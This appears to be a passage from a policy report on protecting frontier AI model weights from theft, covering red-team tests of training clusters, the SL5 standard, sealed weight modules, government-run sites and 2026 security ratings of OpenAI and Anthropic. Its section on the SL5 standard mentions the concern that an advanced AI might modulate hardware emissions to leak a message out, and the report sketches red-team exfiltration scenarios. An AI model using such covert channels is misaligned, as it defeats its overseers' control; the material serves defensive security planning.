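CISA can test federal civilian agencies without warning them. In a 2023 test, its team spent five months inside a large agency before telling the security staff, who did not appear to be investigating (CISA, 2024). Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange activity on the network, but the security team didn't know about it. A bug had also caused one of CISA's tools to send 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, which the agency's tools didn't flag as unusual. At that rate, a thief could take a 2-terabyte model in 250 afternoons, or 25 after tenfold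 compression. After telling the security staff about the test, CISA's team spent three months helping them improve.

The newest advisory, from August 2026, compares two organizations that CISA tested at the same time with nearly identical methods. One was a water utility and the other was in the government services sector, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The water utility isolated infected computers within 20 minutes. The other organization had so many false alarms that it missed the real ones, and closed one genuine alert because nobody could identify the server's owner, according to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*.

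The utility's response forced the red team to continue from an "assumed breach", in which testers start with access they did not gain themselves. Even then, the utility's staff caught some of the later activity (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). The headline of Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, gives the utility a pass. That is generous, because CISA ended up with full control of the main network and access to the cloud systems at both organizations (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*).

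### What a test of a training cluster would cover

A penetration test of a training cluster needs a different goal from a test of a bank's payment system, since a thief would want to copy the weights and leave everything running. The developer could put a dummy checkpoint, a file of random numbers as large as the real one, in the same storage system under the same access rules, and the testers would try to get it out. This would test the alarms against a realistic theft without the testers having to copy real weights.

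The scenarios should cover all three kinds of access point:

| Access point | Where the testers start | What they try to do | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | As a visitor, a delivery driver or a repair contractor | Reach a rack that holds weights, or remove a marked drive from the disposal bin | They leave a harmless tag and plug nothing into live machines |
| Cyber | On a researcher's laptop, then with an administrator's account | Reach the checkpoints or the servers' management controllers, and send out the dummy file | They copy only the dummy file and change no firmware |
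| Personnel | With a volunteer who plays a bribed engineer, or on the phone to the helpdesk | Get a colleague to approve a copy, lend a badge or reset a password | They offer no real bribes, make no threats and leave families alone |

At least one scenario should combine these routes, for example by having a contractor install a device that the hackers then use. The developer would have to ask for this specifically, because physical attacks may fall outside a CBEST test, according to the Bank of England. The Bank does want insiders and suppliers considered in every test. For insider scenarios, it suggests using real user profiles and working devices, which would make the volunteer in the table more convincing.

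Testers can measure how much of the dummy file gets past the egress limit in a week, then calculate how long the rest would take, without waiting for the whole file to leave. They should also try compressing a real but unimportant model, because a dummy file of random numbers barely compresses and would make theft look slower than it is.

Side channels need a separate assessment. Engineers with suitable receivers can measure the signals that leak through the walls, but a team of hackers probably can't judge whether a foreign intelligence service could use them.

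### Who would have to agree

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime, even for someone who means well. CBEST testers need contracts that protect them under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and American testers need similar permission. A developer that rents its cluster can't give all the necessary permission alone, because the cloud company controls the machines, another firm may own the building, and other customers may have data there.

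In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired two testers to check the security of a county courthouse, but the county hadn't agreed to the test, and the sheriff arrested them. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. At an AI cluster with armed guards, a similar misunderstanding could get someone killed, so the head of the guard force should know about the test and be ready to stop it.

No US agency has clear authority to order a penetration test at a private AI developer. CISA can help companies that ask, and the NSA can take part under NSPM-11 if the company is willing. Congress could require tests, or agencies could make them a condition of large contracts.

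The British division of labor would suit AI developers better than sending in a government red team every time. Private testers would do the hacking, while a government agency would approve the scenarios and check the repairs. The NSA could supply intelligence without entering a company's network, which would ease some of the distrust described earlier. NIST's AI center has the technical staff to oversee the work, but it would need legal authority to require repairs.

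CISA may also lack the staff for all this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quoted a former contractor as saying that cuts in early 2025 had eliminated a CISA red team, affecting more than 100 people, and then a second team. CISA denied laying off its red team and said it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplication. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that about 774 employees also took buyouts that year.

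CISA's October 2026 strategy starts a review of the agency's services and directs resources to infrastructure whose disruption would do the most harm, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. AI clusters could rank low by that measure, because copying a model does not disrupt the cluster.

### Protecting the training run

Developers will worry about the cost of an interruption. For example, if a cluster had 100,000 chips and each cost $2 an hour, every lost hour would cost $200,000. But long runs already have to recover from frequent hardware failures, so a tester who accidentally crashes one server causes a problem developers are used to handling.

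Damage that goes unnoticed is worse than obvious damage, because a tester who altered the real weights might spoil weeks of work before anyone found out. The testers should have no permission to change real checkpoints, and if they find a way to do so anyway, they should stop and report it. The developer can also record a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint before the test and check that it still matches afterward.

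Testers should do riskier work, such as tampering with firmware or plugging in devices, between training runs or on a few spare racks with the same equipment and settings as the live cluster. The rest of the test should use the live cluster, because a copy wouldn't have the same tired staff, forgotten accounts and false alarms.

Someone also has to tell the testers from real intruders. During the 2023 test of the federal agency, CISA found that an unknown party had exploited the same flaw its team had used. The control group should therefore compare every suspicious event with the testers' log, and call off the test if any event doesn't match.

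### Keeping the results secret

The final report would list weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. Firms tested under CBEST use a code name for the project and remove staff names, network addresses and other technical details before the regulator sees the report. An AI developer should go further and keep the full version on a computer with no network connection, where government reviewers can read it without taking a copy. The developer could also divide the report by attack route, so that the people fixing the locks don't learn about the flaws in the storage system.

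The testing firm is a target too. In 2020 state-backed hackers broke into FireEye, an American security company, and stole the tools its red teams used on clients. Testers should delete their notes and data once the developer has what it needs. They also have to remove every program and account they created, and a second team should check that nothing remains. CISA broke into the infrastructure operator through something another tester had left behind.

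The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between assessments because a new team brings new methods. But for an AI developer, each new team also adds to the number of people who know where the cluster is weak. Rotating between two or three well-vetted teams would be a reasonable compromise.

Publishing lessons from penetration tests is harder for AI than for banking. Regulators can describe the results from 13 financial firms without identifying any of them, but there are so few leading AI developers that readers could guess which one had failed. An agency could wait until the repairs are finished and combine several companies' results.

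### How often to repeat it

Europe's three-year interval between tests is too long for a training cluster, because in that time a developer may train several generations of models and replace much of its hardware. Even a single CBEST test takes nine to 12 months, and repairs can take another year or more, so the developer could end up fixing a system it is about to retire.

A sensible schedule would include a full test before a new site holds valuable weights, then one every year. Smaller tests should follow any major change to the network, the storage system or the software that handles the weights. Once a weakness is fixed, the developer should have the testers retry the route that exploited it. The infrastructure operator in CISA's test had installed a protective filter in front of its outdated server but left it in a mode that monitored traffic without blocking it, which a retest would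 probably have revealed.

### Has any government tested an AI developer?

There is no public record of a government carrying out a full penetration test, covering people, buildings and networks, at an AI developer's training cluster. Agencies may have done so in secret, since neither they nor the developer would have much reason to announce it.

Governments have tested AI companies' products. In 2025 NIST's AI center found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer, and OpenAI fixed them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of several companies' models. This work protects users and helps prevent misuse, but it doesn't show whether someone could steal a checkpoint.

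Private testers have published more than government testers, mostly about single flaws. In 2024 the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and showed that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. In January 2025 Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing chat histories and secret keys. Gladstone's visit to a data center covered physical security, but the public version of its report describes an inspection, not an attempted theft. Outside assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2026.

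### How much a clean result is worth

A successful break-in proves that a usable route into the cluster exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none does, because the testers may have chosen the wrong route or run out of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cluster has an 80 percent chance of containing a usable route and that the testers would find such a route 60 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists is still about 62 percent. A company that advertised a clean result as proof of safety would therefore be making a mistake.

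Penetration tests differ most from real attacks when the attacker is a foreign state, the kind of attacker this report is most concerned with. RAND describes two classes of state attacker, and both can spend a year or more on one operation. A CBEST team has about 14 weeks, and it can't blackmail anyone or intercept a shipment of servers. The testers partly make up for this by reporting what else they could have done with more time, but their answer is a guess.

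The NSA could imitate a top state attacker better than any private company, but it would be reluctant to use the most valuable vulnerabilities it keeps secret in a test, where the defenders might discover them. The developer can instead give the testers the access that such a vulnerability would provide, such as control of one server or one administrator's account, and see what happens next. An AI developer should start at least one scenario this way and measure how much of the dummy checkpoint leaves before anyone cuts the connection.

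## The SL5 standard and models run inside government laboratories

A company that wants to keep out the most capable states has to plan for it years before it can run a penetration test. Such a test may reveal that a building leaks radio signals or that a hacked server can read a chip's memory, but by then the building is finished and the chips are installed. The SL5 standard, whose first revision came out in May 2026, turns the highest of RAND's security levels into requirements that a company can put into a building plan or a purchase contract.

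The SL5 Task Force wrote the standard. Thiergart leads the group with Phil Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. The task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group selected controls from the NIST catalog that RAND used for its SL3 list, filled in the details that NIST leaves to each organization, and added advice specific to AI.

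The first revision of the SL5 standard covers only what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, custom hardware and trained staff. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Starting with these is sensible, but a company could follow the whole document and still fall well short of SL5. The complete version will build on the rules for cloud services that hold the US military's secret information.

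### Buildings and people

Any machine that can reach the protected models must be inside a Red Zone, which the company builds to the rules US intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that blocks sound and radio signals and normally has no windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in unnoticed. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

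Within the Red Zones, the weights stay on isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Data leaving the Red Zone from an enclave must travel through hardened, alarmed conduits even if it is encrypted, which is stricter than the government's rule for its own rooms for handling secrets. The racks in an enclave also need shielding that cuts escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The task force worries that spies could pick up these signals with antennas, and that an advanced AI might deliberately vary the hardware's emissions to send a message out.

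The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to protected models and the systems that guard them. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

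That last rule could be very hard to follow in practice, because researchers also have to be in a Red Zone to use the protected network. The company would need to clear most of them to the highest level and find escorts for the rest. A later revision of the standard will probably have to relax the rule for offices.

### Chips and suppliers

The standard calls for AI accelerators whose protections hold even if an intruder fully controls the server, as the thief imagined by Brown and colleagues did. Each accelerator keeps its own keys, rejects firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, and stops the server from reading the memory that holds the weights. The accelerators also encrypt what they send each other, and may erase their data if they detect tampering. Chipmakers have to include these features before they finalize a design for manufacturing, so AI companies need to ask for them years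 before they buy the chips.

Companies should also use several suppliers, inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Sampling works well for finding a flaw that every chip shares, but it easily misses a few altered chips. If a spy had tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the company tested 1,000, it would have only about a 10 percent chance of testing at least one of the 10.

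Encrypted traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Government contractors can get stronger devices certified by the NSA, and can use a program of trusted chip factories that is closed to companies without government contracts. The task force notes that a company may need government help with both, and with vetting staff.

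### How researchers would get anything done

To keep research productive, the task force applies the tightest rules only to the enclaves. Only tested and signed code may run inside an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Elsewhere on the protected network, researchers can quickly try out unreviewed code in confined environments, and AI models can run experiments in the same way.

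The outgoing limit described earlier also applies at the enclave's edge, and the company can save capacity by sending out less. For example, a strong model in the enclave could design an experiment and send out only a short plan, which a weaker model outside would turn into code and run. The company can also discard the strong model's long reasoning and send out only its answer.

In 2025 Thiergart warned that it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to work next to a data center. The standard partly avoids this problem by letting a company connect Red Zones in different places, so the servers could be in Nevada and the researchers in a secure office in San Francisco.

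Selling the model is harder. The protected network has no outside connections, so the company couldn't offer the model as an ordinary online service. It might keep its most dangerous model for internal research and sell weaker ones, but then the model that cost the most to protect would earn nothing directly. The lost revenue could easily exceed the cost of the walls and guards.

Training across several distant sites is another unsolved problem. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and the standard forbids network links between enclaves. Staff have to carry anything too large for the outgoing limit, such as a full checkpoint, on encrypted drives. That works for delivering a finished model but not for training across sites, because chips working on the same training run need to exchange data constantly.

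The task force also left these questions for later:

- how low to set the limit on outgoing data
- whether suitable accelerators will be available in time
- how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard
- how closely a company can monitor staff under privacy laws in states such as California
- whether a company's own certification of a Red Zone is worth as much as the government's

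The SL5 standard requires companies to screen all incoming data for poisoned examples and malicious prompts, but says that today's best detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

### A sealed module for the weights

A more radical way to protect a finished model is the sealed hardware module that RAND suggested in 2024. The module would do all the computing with the weights internally and output only permitted kinds of answer. Gekker and colleagues call it a secure weight module and explain what engineers would have to develop.

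Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would remove most of these components, including the operating system and drivers, and its chip can carry out only the operations needed to run a model. The chip keeps the weights in memory that can be written only once, separate from the memory for questions and answers. Fixed pathways between the two are meant to stop weights from ending up in an answer. An independent monitor raises an alarm if the chip does anything unexpected. Because the chip is much simpler than an ordinary GPU, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that some kinds of leak are impossible.

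The module is still a proposal, and Gekker and colleagues think the full version is several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing casings that can withstand attack in a state's laboratory could alone take 18 months to four years. The module would also have to run large models with little slowdown, perhaps less than 10 percent.

Even a perfect casing wouldn't stop distillation, because someone could still train a copy on the model's answers. The module could return less detail about the probability of each word, hide the model's reasoning, or add a little random noise, but each of these can make the model less useful. Cryptographers spent decades working out how a sealed device can use a secret key without revealing it, and nobody has done the equivalent work for AI.

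The module described in the agenda would also do little to protect a training cluster. Training changes the weights at every step, so they can't be kept in memory that can be written only once. A thief could steal the checkpoints before the company loaded the finished model into the module.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Some commercial models already run in places with government security, including Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for researchers from three national laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI staff with security clearances would advise on safety, and the nuclear security work would undergo a "careful and selective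 review".

Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025. By August it was running o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and working on safeguards against biological threats.

The network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. People therefore carried the weights in by hand in cases, according to the blog post *classified frontier* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory explained in its announcement who holds the encryption keys or what happens to the weights when the agreement ends.

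An air gap makes theft over the internet much harder, but it protected only the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, which gave OpenAI a second copy to guard. OpenAI was also offering o3 to the public from its own servers, which were probably easier to attack. The isolation does more for the laboratory, because its scientists can give the model secret information without sending it to OpenAI's servers.

To train a new model, the laboratory would need a far larger machine than Venado and the electricity to run it. Venado has 2,560 accelerators. A training run that needed 100,000 similar chips for three months would take almost ten years on Venado, even if it lost no time to breakdowns.

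Training a model would also require moving much more in and out of the facility than installing o3 did. Installing o3 meant bringing in a finished set of files for a modest number of scientists to use. A training run needs a huge stream of data, frequent code changes, replacements for failed chips, and researchers who can diagnose problems, many of whom have no clearance. Those researchers would also go home knowing any new algorithmic insights the work produced. Los Alamos is therefore good evidence that a company can deliver a finished model to a sealed network, but weak evidence that a company could develop one there.

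### Three ways to run a secure site

A company that wanted this level of protection for training could build its own site to the SL5 standard. It could also run the site itself while the government supplied guards, auditors or clearances, or it could train its models in a government-owned facility.

| | Company site built to SL5 | Company site with government guards or clearances | Government-owned site |
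|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly the company's | Shared | Mostly the taxpayer's |
| Speed | 2028 or 2029 at best, perhaps after 2030 | Audits could start soon, but clearances are slow and a new building takes just as long | Quick for a finished model on an existing machine, years for a new training cluster |
| Accountability | The company certifies itself | Federal auditors check the company | Congress and inspectors general oversee the agency |
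| Who gains power | The company's executives | Both, with some ability to block each other | The president and the agency in charge |

The task force is aiming for a company site to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach SL4 on their own in two to three years, but that SL5 will take at least five and need active help from national security agencies. The later date seems more likely, since the standard's first revision leaves many questions open and depends on chips that may not be ready in time.

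### The case for leaving it to companies

Thiergart argues for adapting government methods instead of copying them, mainly because AI companies can't exclude noncitizens or divide up their research as strictly as a secret weapons program does, and can't wait for government clearances. Under the SL5 standard, a company can design its own vetting and change its rules when they hinder its work.

A security breach can harm the public more than the company, which weakens voluntary guidance and is a problem here too. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that the share of companies using AI-powered systems to manage cybersecurity rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. If someone tampered with a model that such systems relied on, the damage would spread far beyond its developer. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose subsidies, tax incentives or government contracts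 that reward proven security. Three of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from such programs, but their economic argument is sound.

A more serious objection is that the company would judge its own work. Under the first revision, its chief security officer or site manager certifies the Red Zones, and both may be under pressure to open on time. Sealed buildings also make it harder for outsiders to learn what a company is doing with its most capable model. An executive who privately controlled such a model might use it to benefit the company or themselves, and few people would know.

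### The case for government guards and clearances

Arnold thinks expecting a commercial company to defend itself against a hostile state is "a recipe for failure". For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centers, federal clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Less dangerous models would face lighter rules or none. He calls the government's share of the cost a co-investment. He doubts that the country needs a full equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

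Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but his classification system would create much more of it. If training methods became state secrets, a researcher could face prosecution for publishing an idea, and outside experts would find it harder to check whether a model was safe. The government might also classify embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones.

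Gekker and colleagues suggest milder options. Instead of putting employees through a full clearance, investigators could check them for ties to foreign intelligence, which would be less of a barrier for noncitizens. Auditors could follow the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every operating nuclear power site. An inspector who is there every day is more likely to notice a propped-open door or a backlog of ignored alarms than an auditor who visits once a year.

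Government guards would add less security than inspectors. They might help against an armed raid, but they wouldn't stop a bribed engineer with a valid badge. They would also give the government physical control of the entrance in a dispute with the company. Private guards trained to a federal standard could provide most of the same protection without that drawback.

### The case for a government site

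The Department of Energy's laboratories already protect nuclear material and secret weapons data, and Gekker and colleagues call them a natural place to start building secure computing for AI companies. The government can provide counterintelligence support at these sites and run them under existing laws for classified work. The roadmap ordered in NSPM-11 could lead to more facilities of this kind.

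But government projects can be slow. The Department of Energy announced two new supercomputers for Los Alamos in October 2025 and expects to fully deploy them in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). A developer may release several generations of models in that time. Government ownership also doesn't solve the supply-chain problem. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both machines around Nvidia's technology (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2026), so they rely on the same kind of commercial suppliers as a company's own cluster.

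Government sites are not always secure either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union while he worked at Los Alamos. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium.

The biggest worry about a government site is what the government could do with the model. A company that hands over its weights for use on an air-gapped network can't remotely monitor their use or change the safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is meant to avoid this. OpenAI runs the models through the cloud, keeps control of its safety systems and involves staff with security clearances, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). This gives the company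 some ability to detect and stop forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance of Americans.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request could have innocent reasons, since a model trained for the public may refuse ordinary military questions. But an agency that owned the building, employed the guards and held the weights could remove a model's refusals without asking anyone. If the model were far more capable than any other, a president could use it against political opponents, and the developer's engineers might never find out.

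Public ownership brings some accountability that companies lack. Congress can cut an agency's budget, inspectors general can investigate, and citizens can request its records. Biddle's documents came from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't apply to private companies. But the act exempts properly classified information, and a secret training site would produce a lot of it.

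A company-run site with resident federal inspectors looks like the best of the three for training the most dangerous models, because the company keeps its researchers and the government checks its security. The inspectors should report to Congress as well as to the president, so that no single official can order them to ignore security problems.

The two sides could also split control of the weights. The SL5 standard already suggests dividing a cryptographic secret between two people for sensitive operations. A company and an agency could do the same, so that neither could copy the weights out of the enclave without the other. The agency might then withhold its half to pressure the company over an unrelated matter, as some developers may fear after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Their contract would therefore need a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a judge with a security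 clearance.

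## How well OpenAI and Anthropic were protected in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the models that foreign intelligence services would most like to steal, and neither company is close to SL5. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah, and Reuters could not verify the story. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but not state operations, even the more routine ones (OC4).

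### Who made the assessments

Little is public about the assessments. Anthropic said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. That article is a small Pakistani technology site's retelling of a Financial Times story, so this detail is somewhat uncertain. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". It is unclear whether she took part in the assessments.

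Assessors without inside access could rate a company too low because they miss a defense it keeps secret, or too high because they credit it with a rule that employees ignore. Still, their rating fits earlier estimates. Thiergart put most leading companies between SL2 and SL3 in 2025, and Attack Surface AI's 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. This agreement is weaker evidence if they all relied on the same public documents.

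If the ratings are right, progress has been slow. RAND published its SL3 measures in May 2024 and now thinks a company could introduce a full set of SL3 controls in six to 12 months.

A company's defenses can also be too uneven for a single number to describe. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems, which is an SL4 measure, according to Attack Surface AI. Its limits on outgoing data partly meet SL4, because the company enforces them in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware. A company can therefore have a few SL4 defenses and still lack a basic SL3 defense.

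RAND's scale may also be out of date, because it defined its attackers before AI could turn software flaws into working exploits. Attack Surface AI reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Ten criminals with a good AI model may now manage attacks that once required a government. If so, the measures on the SL3 list no longer stop all the attackers they were meant to stop.

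Ynet, an Israeli news site, noted that the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. But the companies hold other secrets. Two days before the story appeared, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. Like an algorithmic insight, a mathematical discovery may be short enough to send out without exceeding any cap on outgoing data.

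### What the companies admit

The strongest evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself, which had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses a few months before selling shares to the public. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, according to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Faisal quotes the report as calling such attackers "out of scope". The admission covers models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The company added that no other leading developer had sufficient protections either.

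The part about insiders matters most for the rating, because SL3 is mainly meant to stop them. A company that can't stop sophisticated insiders is plausibly a little below SL3.

Anthropic also had several embarrassing lapses in 2026. In March it misconfigured its website's publishing system, which revealed information about Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began offering the model to a limited set of partners.

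Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that in October, red teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, where staff message each other about their work, through flaws in other companies' software. This kind of risk was already known, because an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. None of these reports describes anyone copying weights. Using a model through a contractor's account is much less serious than stealing it, because the developer can close the account. But the lapses involved ordinary carelessness and outside suppliers, and a foreign state could exploit either without its best tools.

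OpenAI has disclosed less. It did not immediately reply to Reuters about the ratings. But Protothema reports that the company called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, which could be true of a company at almost any security level.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes a useful promise of extra security during development for any model that has reached the "Critical" level of danger, or that OpenAI expects to reach it. This applies even to models the company never plans to release. Attack Surface AI objects that the policy gives few details of the extra measures, and that some internal models may never go through the tests that would trigger them. For example, developers make versions without safeguards for research and might not test each one.

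Google's policy is more specific about security levels. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and about SL4 for one that could do the work of whole research teams. These are targets for future models, so outsiders can't tell from them how secure Google is now. They may soon apply, though. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI was helping to build better AI.

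### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, four days before the ratings came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies have to slow down enough to build AI safely, but calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

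Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then, and that no security incident had prompted the decision.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the other measures. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write.

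The restricted clusters are probably the most important of these changes, because they should reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Anthropic hasn't said how many people have access, how much data can leave, or whether the hardware enforces the limit. Replacing outside software should help against attacks like the one on Slack, but new software has flaws too, and fewer people outside the company will be looking for them.

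Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage that Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes, he insisted that this didn't mean the company had been unusually insecure, because AI tools were finding similar numbers across the industry. He may well be right, but the number is hard to interpret. A harmless wrong setting and a flaw that exposes every checkpoint could each count as one issue, and nobody outside the company knows how many serious ones remain. Fixing them is clearly worthwhile, since attackers can run the same kind of search.

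Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training begins, and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. The essay also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, when it told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights. The author is sceptical but believes Anthropic really did postpone something, because lying in such a filing is legally dangerous.

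### Why a company might do too little

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He wrote that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead over the closest rival, or about a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese developer.

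Waiting also sets a developer back more than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a week spent on locks and access rules delays about twice as much progress as it did then. Competitors haven't stopped, either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, although it must have trained them before Anthropic announced its delay.

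Money is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, so it can afford guards and shielded rooms, but it can't easily buy more of its best engineers' time. Rosen said that real protection against states would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive material. These measures all slow research.

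The company loses time this way, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, which has no say in whether executives postpone a training run. Investors have more influence, and Anthropic warned them that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of better security.

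Another problem is that if several companies have similar models, a thief only has to rob one of them, so even a very public-spirited company can't solve the problem alone. As an invented example, suppose three companies each have a 30 percent chance of losing a top model within two years, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one model gets stolen is about 66 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the total falls only to about 53 percent, but if all three do, it falls to about 14 percent. A careful company might therefore see little point in slowing down by itself. A determined thief would make this worse by choosing the least protected of the three.

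Amodei hopes that competition can also make companies more responsible. When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". This could work for a practice like publishing safety research, but it seems less likely to work for security. Researchers themselves have to put up with searches and locked-down laptops, and some might choose a company because it has fewer of them.

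### What the rules already require

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Two sets of rules do address model weights directly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking promises in its own framework. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so it's legally safest for a company to promise little. Developers also have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so the law wouldn't require them to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model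 and kept it for its own use.

Companies can also treat the law as a formality. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real". That may be unfair, since there can be good legal reasons to keep a binding document short. Either way, the more ambitious commitments may not be in the document that the state can enforce.

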